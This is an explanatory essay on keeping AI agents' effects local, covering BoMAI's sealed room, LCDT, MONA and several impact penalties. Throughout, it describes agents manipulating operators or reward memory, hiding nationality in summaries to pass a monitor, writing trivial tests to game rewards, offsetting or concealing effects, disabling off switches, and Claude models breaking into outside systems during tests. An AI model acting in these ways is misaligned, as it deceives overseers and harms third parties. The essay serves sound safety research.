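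A deadline has a similar effect in the row of flats. Suppose the controller cares only about the temperature of flat 0 over the next ten steps, and heat leaks are the only connection between flats. A heater setting first changes flat $d$ after $d+1$ steps, and the extra warmth takes another $d$ steps to return to flat 0. Warmth from flat 4 can return by step 9, but warmth from flat 5 can't return until step 11, so the controller has no reason to control flat 5 or any flat beyond it. The controller still warms flat 5 from step 6 onwards, because removing an incentive doesn't prevent accidental effects.

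### The agent has to believe the diagram

The diagram describes the real room, but BoMAI plans with a learned world model. In the long run, the model's predictions about what follows from BoMAI's usual behaviour become accurate, but they can still be wrong about actions it has never tried.

Cohen and colleagues give an example that threatens the whole design. The rewards are stored in the computer's memory, which can be changed. In one world model, the reward is the number the operator typed, while in another it is whatever a certain memory cell ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the data perfectly. But under the second model, BoMAI has a reason to trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the cell. They conclude that "nice" properties of a causal diagram don't guarantee that an agent in that situation behaves nicely.

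As no data can separate the two models, the *prior* has to, meaning the probability that BoMAI gives each model before it has seen anything. In BoMAI, each world model is a small computer program that runs in two phases. During an episode it predicts replies and rewards, using only $\ell$ cells of memory. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but cannot output anything. The prior weight of a model $\nu$ falls with the memory it uses during episodes:

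$$w(\nu) \propto \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

A model that takes the reward from the operator can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut, simulating only the room and computing what happened elsewhere after the episode ends. A model that takes the reward from a tampered memory cell cannot do this, because it must compute the outside world's effect on the cell before it can output the reward. If that takes 100 more cells and $\beta$ is one half, the model's prior probability is about $10^{30}$ times lower. An agent that believes the outside is frozen during the episode sees no way to gain by changing it.

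Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, extend the penalty to the program's internal states, with each doubling of their number counting as one more cell. (Otherwise a program could avoid the penalty by storing information in its states.)

They call a model *benign* if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that depend on BoMAI's actions in the same episode. The safety proof rests on what they call the Space Requirements Assumption: any model that is accurate enough and not benign needs more memory during episodes than the true model does. The theorem is then

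$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P(\text{from some episode onwards, BoMAI's top model is always benign}) = 1$$

where the top model is the one BoMAI considers most probable and plans with.

The proof is by contradiction. An earlier theorem of Hutter's shows that the top model eventually becomes arbitrarily accurate. If it were still not benign, then by the assumption it would need more memory than the true model. But a small enough $\beta$ almost certainly rules that out. Suppose the prior makes all the models that need more memory, taken together, a million times less likely than the true model. To keep returning to the top, they would have to keep assigning the data at least a million times the probability that the true model does, and the chance of that is at most one in a million. By lowering $\beta$, the designer can make the prior probability of these models as small as needed relative to that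 of the true model.

The evidence for the assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and found the smallest neural network that scored above the median on each. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks, from 8 units for a pendulum with three variables to 1,600 for a walking robot with 24. Another walking task with 24 variables needed only 400, so difficulty matters as well as size. These networks also chose actions, whereas the assumption is about models that predict. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison only as a sign that the assumption can be tested, and suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it.

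David Krueger, an AI researcher, raised a more specific doubt about an earlier version of BoMAI that penalised computing time instead of memory. To predict what the operator will type, a model may have to simulate the operator thinking about what to do after leaving. It could then reuse that work to predict the outside world, so the dangerous model would need less extra computing time than it seems to. Cohen replied that no operator imagines everything that an accurate model of the future needs. That is probably true, but it shows only that the dangerous model needs some extra computing time. The same doubt applies to the version that penalises memory.

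### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that BoMAI is safe "from some episode onwards" but gives no estimate of which one, and a single bad episode before then could do serious harm. Cohen and colleagues offer an informal reason for optimism. BoMAI should learn early, perhaps from the mentor, that opening the door ends its rewards. It should take much longer to learn enough about the outside world, which it never sees, to make elaborate plans there.

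One commenter argued that, for a result of this kind, the earlier version of BoMAI didn't need its special defences against models that take the reward from the computer's memory. If a false model leads BoMAI to tamper with something and the expected reward never comes, the model loses credibility. This can happen only finitely often, so as long as no attempt succeeds, the attempts eventually stop whatever the prior was. People want an agent that never tries, and the commenter was not convinced that the defences achieved this. Cohen answered that the proof shows that BoMAI corrects its predictions about dangerous actions without ever having to test them. This is an advantage, but the theorem as stated would also hold for an agent that behaved dangerously for its first thousand episodes.

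The quality of the answers is a separate problem, because BoMAI has an incentive to convince the operator and needs to be correct only as far as the operator can tell. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, imagined an operator who describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the right answer is yes, BoMAI will say no, because the episode and its rewards end if the operator leaves for the hospital. Letting the operator enter one total reward at any time would remove that incentive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expected that people who relied on answers that only look good would fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

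Cohen and colleagues think bad answers are a safe kind of failure, since the operators can leave, find the mistake and return better informed. In the next episode, they could ask for the best argument against the previous proposal. Dai pointed out that this argument is also optimised to sound good, so it needs a counter-argument, and so on through an exponentially growing tree of arguments. Another variant puts two competing agents in the room to criticise each other, and makes both lose if the door opens early.

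Dai's other objection matters more for side effects. To get full reward, BoMAI might give the operator a persuasive view of the world in which it deserves full reward, and the operator might then spread that view to others, though BoMAI would not be aiming for that. Cohen replied that surprising things happen when something optimises for them, and that nothing in BoMAI optimises for a catastrophe outside. That makes any particular disaster unlikely, but a persuasive idea can have an $R$ above 1, in which case its effects outside have no obvious limit. The theorem concerns what BoMAI has reason to bring about, so it does not bound what happens after the operator leaves.

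All of this assumes that the seal works. Cohen's proposed room is a glass box inside a concrete box inside another concrete box, with near-vacuums between them and a Faraday cage outside to block radio signals. The operator types by blocking laser beams. The computer runs a formally verified operating system, meaning its correctness has been proved mathematically, and its memory is erased if air leaks into either vacuum. Cohen and colleagues say a nation or a large company could afford it.

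One critic still would not trust the room to contain a superintelligent AI, which may understand physics better than its designers. The critic thought the safety comes from how easily BoMAI can manipulate its operator into giving full reward, since it will never attempt anything harder. On this view, a more sceptical operator makes the system more useful but also gives it more reason to look for a way out. Cohen disagreed, and said that BoMAI lacks outside goals if and only if the box is secure. In that case, the seal and the incentive argument are not independent protections. If outside effects can get back into the room during an episode, the diagram has a new route to the reward, which BoMAI has a reason to use.

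BoMAI is also impossible to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world and a vast number of alternatives to it. Cohen and colleagues hope its design will carry over to practical systems, much as the theory of perfect play in games came before programs that play well.

### Planning as if nobody else will react

One reader asked Cohen whether the box has to work, or whether the agent only has to believe that it does. LCDT, a variant of causal decision theory that Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger proposed in 2021, resembles the second option. Before an LCDT agent compares its options, it removes from its causal diagram every influence of its own decision on other agents' decisions. It then plans as if other agents will do what it already expected of them, no matter what it does.

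An LCDT controller would have no reason to frighten the tenants with a message about a heating failure, or to send them a useful warning, because in the diagram it plans with, no message changes what a tenant does. It could still warm flat 1 or black out the row, because those effects pass through walls and fuses, which are not agents. If it sent a message for some other reason, such as keeping a log, it would predict no reaction from the tenants. An impact measure calculated from the same diagram would miss every side effect that passes through a person.

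Evidence alone won't necessarily remove such a false belief, since the agent never learned it from evidence. The rule makes the cut again at each decision, even if the agent knows that the tenants answered all of yesterday's messages. But the agent then uses one picture of the tenants to explain the past and another to plan, so the results of its own actions will keep surprising it. Training could also easily undo the cut. If influencing people raises the reward, training will favour any internal change that restores the missing arrows, unless the designers can detect and penalise such changes.

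The rule also depends on what counts as an agent. A controller can plan to act through a tenant's smart thermostat or the building's management company if it does not classify them as agents, and training may favour counting fewer things as agents. LCDT better handles another concern from the BoMAI discussion, that an agent might build a successor with a different decision rule. As long as an LCDT agent classifies the successor as an agent, it expects no benefit from influencing the successor's decisions.

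BoMAI's belief about the outside world has the advantage of being true. As long as the door works, learning more about the room gives BoMAI no reason to abandon that belief, whereas an LCDT agent gains evidence against its own planning model as it learns more about people.

### Rewarding only the next step

A designer can also leave the agent's beliefs alone and change what training rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, do this with a method whose full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It targets *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and in particular hacks that need several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ with only

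$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing what it leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues show, using Everitt's definition, that an ordinary agent has an instrumental control incentive on every later state and reward when it acts, while a MONA agent has one only on the current state and its current rewards. A MONA agent therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick that would earn reward three steps later. It still has a reason to make the overseer think well of its current action.

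For the heating controller, this removes any reason to warm flat 1 for the sake of flat 0's temperature later. It also removes a reason to be careful. If an overload blows the fuse now and the flats cool one step later, a controller that scores only the next temperature has no reason to avoid blowing the fuse. The approval has to discourage it instead, so the overseer needs to know about the fuse.

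The experiments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then code, and it was rewarded when the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The experiment used ten random seeds for each method.

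In the second, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality, yet it almost never triggered a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the summary's tone, describing an English applicant more doubtfully than a Welsh one with identical finances. Swapping the nationalities made its performance collapse but did not change the MONA model's performance.

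The model probably did not learn to hide nationality to evade its monitor. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The result still gives little reassurance about channel limits, because a text channel that looked clean carried exactly the information it was supposed to leave out.

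The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the results released with MONA to confirm the contrast between the two methods, and then replaced the perfect approval signal with one learned from data:

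| Training method | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended | Approximate training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 1,000,000 |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The last row gives little evidence about safety. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has no opportunity to cheat, and most settings had only a single run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the cheating back.

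How the overseer forms its approval matters a great deal. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried having a frozen copy of the model make the final decision, then used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The hidden code came back because the agent learned to write summaries that steered the frozen copy. At the extreme, waiting to see how everything turns out and approving accordingly is ordinary reinforcement learning. Approval is safest when the overseer can predict the consequences unaided, but such an overseer will also reject good plans that they don't understand.

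MONA does not prevent harm that an agent can do in a single step, such as a web request that deletes a database. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps too small to do unacceptable damage, but say this may be hard for a very capable agent. They also note that a model may pursue a hack for reasons that its training never rewarded. They do not recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough and the loss of performance is not worth it.

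### When the box was open all along

During Anthropic's tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems without having to escape an isolated environment. The evaluators believed the models had no internet access, but the connection was live.

The argument about Cohen's room was mostly over whether a superintelligent agent could get through the vacuum and the concrete. In Anthropic's tests, the evaluators wrongly believed that the agent was sealed off. A checker should therefore confirm that there is no connection to the outside, as with any other missing arrow in the causal diagram, by trying to get a signal out before the agent starts and monitoring from outside for as long as it runs.

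A live connection would also defeat BoMAI's timing argument. Signals cross the planet in a fraction of a second, so outside effects could in turn affect the agent many times within one episode. MONA's shorter horizon would help more, but only against plans that need several steps.

The incidents are also evidence against relying on an agent's false belief that it is isolated. Whatever the models believed, telling them that the outside was simulated gave them no reason to leave it alone. For an agent whose task is to break into things, it may well have been a reason to interfere with the outside.

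### Choices that go together

Even a perfect seal and a true causal diagram leave one gap, because some decision theories let an agent care about more than what its action causes. Suppose the same control program runs in a thousand unconnected buildings. A causal controller treats the other copies' choices as given. But a controller that reasons "whatever I choose, my copies will choose too" treats its decision as a decision for all thousand buildings. If its goal covers heating in all of them, it may accept a worse result in its own building for the sake of the others, even though it cannot reach them. Turner's threat across the two halves of a universe relies on similar reasoning.

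A commenter asked whether this could undo BoMAI's separation between episodes. The agent in episode 117 might see itself as playing a game with the agents in episodes 116 and 118 and trade rewards with them, although none gains directly from helping the others. Over many episodes, that would amount to the long-term planning that the door was supposed to prevent. Cohen answered that BoMAI uses causal decision theory, so it does not treat correlations between its choices and those of the other agents as reasons to act. That settles the question for BoMAI because its designers specified how it makes decisions. A trained neural network has no written decision rule to inspect, so a checker would have to test how it chooses when it knows that copies of it face the same choice.

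## Penalising effects outside the permitted region

Another approach puts the outside world back into the agent's goal by penalising changes the agent causes beyond the permitted region. This gives the agent a reason to avoid even the accidental effects that a short planning horizon ignores. But once a distant variable affects the agent's score, the agent also has a reason to control that variable, and some penalties would make it extend its influence further than it would with no penalty.

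### Billions of distant variables

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the AI is switched on with the world in which it never was. Let $X$ be the event that the start signal gets through the unstable gas, and $\neg X$ the event that the gas blocks it. For any possible world $w$, let $V_w$ be the rounded values of all the chosen variables. The penalty in $U = u - \mu R$ is then

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

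This is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one description of the world.

The AI estimates these probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure billions of variables. The definitions can also be rough, because the protection comes from the size and variety of the list. For example, the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange can be defined as whatever signal arrives on a certain wire. Other entries are the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the rotation speed of Io, one of Jupiter's moons. The hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing something on the list. The penalty has to work before the AI gains that power, because an AI that already controlled the world could set every variable to any value.

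Some variables have to stay off the list, such as the AI's own electricity use, which immediately shows whether the AI is on. The whole county's electricity use can stay on the list if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise. Choosing which variables to leave out amounts to defining a permitted region.

In the row of flats, suppose the list has one entry, the temperature of flat 6 in one-degree bands. Under the baseline, that temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 15 and 25 °C. Holding flat 0 ten degrees above its baseline warms flat 6 by 0.16 degrees, which changes the probability of any band by at most 0.016. Blowing the shared fuse in winter eventually cools flat 6 to the outdoor temperature, say 0 °C, and the probability of that band goes from zero to nearly one. The penalty is about 60 times larger even though the fuse is not on the list, but the controller's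 world model does have to include the fuse.

An impact measure can also give far too much weight to a distant variable. *Low impact agency* describes a hypothetical AI that measures impact by how much mass ends up out of place. The AI calculates that its actions have unbalanced the Earth very slightly, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. By this measure, killing everyone on Earth would have a negligible impact in comparison. The review concludes that the measure has to reflect what people care about.

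Armstrong and Levinstein's second proposal does this indirectly. It takes a large set of utility functions, ideally including everything humans might value, and penalises the AI if learning that it was switched on would noticeably change the expected score on any of them.

### Searching the future for traces

If someone lived in nineteenth-century London and no trace of them survives, they probably had little effect on the world. Armstrong and Levinstein base a third measure on this idea, and *Reduced impact AI*, an online post by Armstrong, works it out in detail. The post takes a slice of the future, such as every point 50 years from now, and lets $S$ stand for the slightly blurred positions and velocities of all the particles in it. A hypothetical reasoner, much better than the AI, examines $S$ and judges whether the AI ever existed. The AI estimates what this reasoner would find, and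 its penalty is the expected value of

$$\frac{P(S \mid X, B)}{P(S \mid \neg X, B)}$$

where $B$ is background knowledge from before the start signal. A ratio close to 1 means that the slice holds almost no evidence either way.

To make that possible, Armstrong has the AI work in a closed room. After an hour, the designers overwrite its memory and shake the room vigorously. The room is there to keep the news of a working AI from changing the future by itself, and it does not have to contain the AI.

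Arbital's article on low impact warns against penalties with a denominator that can get close to zero, because the agent may spend all its effort on making tiny chances of enormous penalties even tinier. Armstrong's ratio has such a denominator. Another problem is that a good enough reasoner with all the data might always detect the AI, however careful it had been. Armstrong and Levinstein have a version that avoids both problems. It gives the reasoner a random sample of the data and asks how large the sample must be before one hypothesis looks ten times likelier than the other. (A larger sample means a better-hidden AI, so the penalty should fall as the sample grows. Their printed formula sets $R$ equal to the sample size, which would reward an AI for being conspicuous.)

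### One permitted way out

An AI that leaves no trace is also no use. In Armstrong's example, a comet is heading for Earth, and a giant laser on the Moon could vaporise it if somebody supplied the coordinates. An AI that supplies them leaves a very large trace, namely a living planet. Armstrong therefore allows the AI to affect the future through one output, $O$, and includes that output on both sides of the comparison. The first formula becomes

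$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X, O) - P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)\big|$$

The penalty compares the world where the AI is on with one where it is off and random fluctuations in a gas type out the right coordinates. This would almost never happen, but the comparison can simply assume that it did. Earth survives in both worlds, so the AI is not penalised for saving it. If the AI also copies itself to a distant server, the copy exists only in the world where the AI was on, so the penalty applies. Low impact here means having no effect except through the message, and Armstrong describes the result as an AI with no back channels.

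The designer writes this channel limit into the AI's goal instead of physically confining the AI, and Armstrong's AI is mobile and largely unconfined. One reader asked what this adds to an ordinary box. Another answered that a more capable AI is better at breaking out of a box, but also better at keeping its own impact low. That is an advantage if the formula measures what the designer meant it to measure.

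However, conditioning on the output exempts all of the output's consequences from the penalty. If $O$ is the heater setting in flat 0, the controller is compared with a random device that happened to choose the same setting. Flat 1 is five degrees warmer in both cases, and if the setting overloads the fuse, the whole row goes cold in both cases. Neither effect is penalised. Only effects through a separate route, such as a message to a tenant's phone, add to the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein say that the output can still be very dangerous, so the designer also needs to limit it directly, for example by capping the heater setting.

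Long outputs create a further problem because a random source produces any given one-kilobyte message with probability $2^{-8192}$. One commenter pointed out that a reasoner would sooner believe almost anything else, for example that aliens had manipulated the gas as a prank. It might then use a very strange picture of the world to judge whether an impact is low. The commenter suggested asking many questions with one-bit answers instead.

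Armstrong and Levinstein also keep the comparison plausible by conditioning on a success that could have happened anyway. For example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and the AI's owners announce that the advice was good if that stock does best. A random pick would have led to the same announcement one time in a thousand, so the comparison world is unusual but plausible.

### Forty-nine years of damage and one of tidying up

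A reader of Armstrong's post objected that the AI could act without restraint for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate 49 years of art and engineering, and whole societies with false memories. He added that even this would not be enough, because light carrying a true picture of those years would already be travelling into space. The AI would have to catch that light and replace it with images of a false history. Mirrors around the solar system might catch it, but the AI would then have to hide the mirrors. Armstrong suggested making the data in the slice more detailed further from Earth to make the deception even harder.

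The reply is that no effect can travel faster than light. If the tidying starts in year 49, its effects can have travelled at most one light-year from Earth by year 50. By then, light from the first 49 years is between 1 and 50 light-years away, where nothing the AI does in the last year can reach it. So although the speed of light is almost useless as a barrier on Earth, it works much better for preserving a record. No telescope is needed 50 light-years away, because the reasoner who reads the record is hypothetical.

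But an AI that hides its work from the first day would leave no evidence of it in the light that escapes. The same reader suggested that the AI could hide the Earth for 49 years by choosing laser coordinates that break the comet into a cloud of dust. The dust would be exempt from the penalty because it would result from the permitted output.

Finer data also make harmless actions easier to detect. Their traces fade only because the data are blurred, so a reasoner with sharp enough data could tell that somebody boiled a kettle because the AI was on. If the reasoner detects harmless and harmful actions equally well, the penalty no longer favours the harmless ones. And since the AI estimates what the reasoner would find, people cannot check the penalty against the record. The escaping light is therefore a good reason to think the penalty would deter the AI from secretly rebuilding a planet,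 but a weak reason to think it would deter harm in a closed room.

### Penalties that push the agent outwards

Everitt's diagrams showed why BoMAI has no reason to affect the outside world, but they also show that a penalised agent does have one. Each variable in the penalty that the agent can affect lies on a chain of arrows from its decisions to its score, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on it. For example, a controller scored only on flat 0 over the next ten steps has no incentive to control flat 10. If the designer adds flat 10's temperature to the penalty, the controller scores higher by holding it at the baseline.

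One result is *offsetting*, in which the agent cancels its own effects. If the controller warms flat 1 by five degrees and then persuades the tenant to open a window, the penalty falls, but the controller has interfered with the tenant more than the heat alone did. Arbital's example is an AI that cures cancer and then causes enough deaths to keep the annual total unchanged, which cancels the effect people wanted.

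Some offsetting is useful, as *Low impact agency* notes. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again. *All's Well That Ends Well* studies penalties whose total size depends only on the agent's final impact. *Low impact agency* describes one such penalty, which is $\gamma d_{t+1} - d_t$ at each step, where $d_t$ is the distance from the baseline and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the discounted sum, the middle terms cancel and leave $\gamma^T d_T$, which depends only on the last step. The total penalty is therefore zero for the robot that closes the door, but it is also zero for an agent that does damage along the way and undoes it by the end, which is the 49-year problem again.

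The agent may also try to keep the rest of the world from changing. In one Arbital example, an AI spreads across galaxies to keep everything outside human bodies as close as possible to the baseline. In another, an AI edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. A penalty meant to keep an agent local can therefore have the opposite effect, because each distant variable the designer adds gives the agent one more distant thing to control.

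This incentive is stronger the further the agent's ordinary effects spread. Perfect control of flat 10 would let the controller avoid only the penalty for a hundredth of a degree, and getting access to that flat's heater would probably cause a larger disturbance. Where something such as the weather amplifies the agent's effects, ordinary work already causes large deviations, so control would avoid a much larger penalty. A penalty on distant changes is therefore safest where influence already fades quickly.

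A second agent can cause the measure to miss a large effect. Suppose flat 0 has two controllers, and each will heat the flat if the other does not. Each compares the world with a baseline in which it does nothing, finds that the other would have kept flat 0 just as warm, and counts its own impact as zero, even though flat 1 is still five degrees warmer. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing this problem first. The problem gets worse if an agent can build its own backup. The backup lowers the penalty on all the agent's later work, so the agent has an incentive to put another capable agent into the world.

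Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy is to make each AI indifferent to the others, which they call a patch for one particular problem. They also exploit the same gap deliberately. Two AIs, Alice and Bob, each work out one coordinate for a laser that has to hit an asteroid. Alice counts her impact only in worlds where Bob is off, and there the laser misses because it lacks his coordinate, so a correct answer from her has low impact. Bob reasons the same way, and together they deflect the asteroid. This works only while neither can find out that the other is on. Two robots that could see each other would have to find some other explanation for what they saw, and nobody could predict what they would do.

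The penalty may also fail to carry over to an AI's successors. An AI that changes how it estimates probabilities may change what the penalty means. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to keep that commitment, but they do not find this fully reassuring. A successor may also learn the wrong rule. If it learns what low impact means only from cases in which a certain other AI is off, then the rule "do nothing if that AI is off, and start a nuclear war if it is on" fits every case it has seen.

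### Why the dial may have no safe setting

Even with a sound measure, the designer has to choose the weight $\mu$. The obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the designer could lower the weight a million times while the AI still does nothing, and that the next reduction could take the AI straight to dangerous behaviour.

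Suppose the AI can do nothing, which scores zero and has no impact. It can also follow a careful plan, with a task score of 0.6 and a penalty $R$ of 0.8, or seize control, with a score of 1 and a penalty of 1. Seizing control beats doing nothing when the penalty weight $\mu$ is below 1. The careful plan beats doing nothing only when $\mu$ is below 0.75, and in that range seizing control is better than both. No value of $\mu$ makes the AI choose the careful plan, because the penalty for a noticeable change is almost as large as the penalty for a catastrophe. Armstrong and Levinstein intend $R$ to have no upper limit, but in their first formula it is a difference between two probabilities, which cannot exceed 1.

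Their rule that the task score should be easy to nearly max out helps here. If the careful plan scores 0.95, the AI chooses it at any weight between 0.25 and about 1.19. But the designer doesn't know these numbers in advance, so cannot tell how small the steps should be or whether a safe range exists. Sometimes there is no safe range, because the mere news that an AI had done something could affect economic policy or the future of AI development, so even the smallest useful act would have a large impact.

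One reader of Armstrong's post added a strategic reason. If an AI expects its designers to lower the weight whenever it does nothing, it can gain by waiting, because its next version would then face a weaker penalty. Armstrong thought designers could block this kind of cooperation between versions.

### Asking what can still be done

Some later measures ignore where a change occurred and ask what the agent can still do afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, score how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. The score, $\text{Reach}(x; y)$, is 1 if the agent is already there, lower if the trip takes longer, and 0 if it is impossible. *Relative reachability* is the average loss compared with the baseline:

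$$d(s_t; b_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(\text{Reach}(b_t; s) - \text{Reach}(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state, $b_t$ is the baseline state and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gives both actions the maximum penalty.

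Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals that it does not pursue, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The goals can be random, because breaking things tends to interfere with many goals, probably including goals the designer forgot to specify. The penalty counts gains in $Q_i$ as well as losses. Otherwise an agent facing shutdown could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on increases the reward it can expect on nearly every goal.

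Either measure still needs a baseline, and small grid worlds show how each choice of baseline can go wrong. The first two failures below come from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, and the third comes from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020).

| Baseline | Failure |
|---|---|
| The starting state | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer cannot eat it |
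| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent opens a door and leaves it open, and the wind knocks over a vase |

In the third case, a forecast can penalise the agent for opening the door. But once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close it. The 2020 paper therefore recommends comparing with a world in which the agent never acted, which again gives the agent a reason to offset its effects.

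The main experiments date from 2018 to 2020, and their agents were far simpler than today's. In the 2019 grid worlds, Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random goals but found that five were enough. They also found that the agent never finished if the penalty weight $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching the target square ended the game and any chance of achieving the other goals, so the net reward for finishing, after scaling, was $1 - \lambda$.

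In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. A single goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, was enough to reduce side effects. In the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In an easier task without new cells, it had 28% of the side effects and again earned more reward. The results were weaker in the other two tasks. The agent had about three-quarters of the ordinary agent's side effects in one, and in the other it had 63% and earned less reward. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight in the easier task, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

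The 2020 future-tasks method rewards an agent for remaining able to do other tasks later. In a puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but an agent using a learned approximation caused about one side effect per game, compared with three for an ordinary agent.

The main weakness of these measures for locality is that they protect the agent's own options. In SafeLife, the agent saw only a window of 25 by 25 cells around itself, and its extra goal depended on what it saw. Suppose the controller's extra goals likewise concern only flat 0, and it can trip a separate fuse serving flat 40. Tripping that fuse doesn't measurably change how well the controller can achieve those goals, so the penalty is practically zero even though the tenant of flat 40 freezes. Adding goals about flat 40 would fix this, but the designer would again need a list of distant variables.

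*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) makes the related criticism that an assistant can weaken a bystander's influence while every state remains reachable, which a reachability measure would not detect. For example, if the controller took over the thermostat in flat 1, the flat could still be at any temperature, but its tenant would no longer choose it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) instead protects the people an agent affects by first ruling out actions that would harm them unacceptably. The agent then pursues its task using the remaining actions.

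### Successors from 2025 and 2026

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because they require the agent's surroundings to be fully observable. Some newer methods relax this requirement. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) connects side-effect avoidance to language agents that use tools, and cites work arguing that each tool's interface should state its effects. For an agent that acts only through tools, these statements would supply some of the arrows in its influence graph.

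Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the adjustable weight with a ranking. The agent's first priority is to wait for human approval, followed by keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, keeping its impact low and, last, doing its task. Its impact measure is a version of attainable utility preservation that works with the agent's beliefs about a world it sees only in part. If $\alpha_4$ is the weight on low impact and $\alpha_5$ the weight on the task, one condition is

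$$\alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

where the task score lies between $-B$ and $B$. An impact penalty of size $|c_{\min}|$ therefore outweighs any possible gain on the task. This removes the sudden jump from useless to dangerous, but it may leave the agent at the useless end. If one of the extra goals concerned the temperature of flat 1, the controller might never heat flat 0. Nayebi also covers agents that create other agents, and proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation even when the agent has learned its five priorities slightly wrong.

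Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the dial but let experience adjust it. Several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, score each proposed action. The agent's penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores of a safe default action. After each step, the weight changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

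where $\ell_t$ measures the harm on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the user will accept, and $\eta$ is the step size. If the default action is harmless and a high enough weight always makes the agent choose it, the long-run average harm is at most about $\alpha$, whatever situations arise.

They tested this on text adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions and five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. These are the averages for one game over ten runs of 100 steps:

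| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

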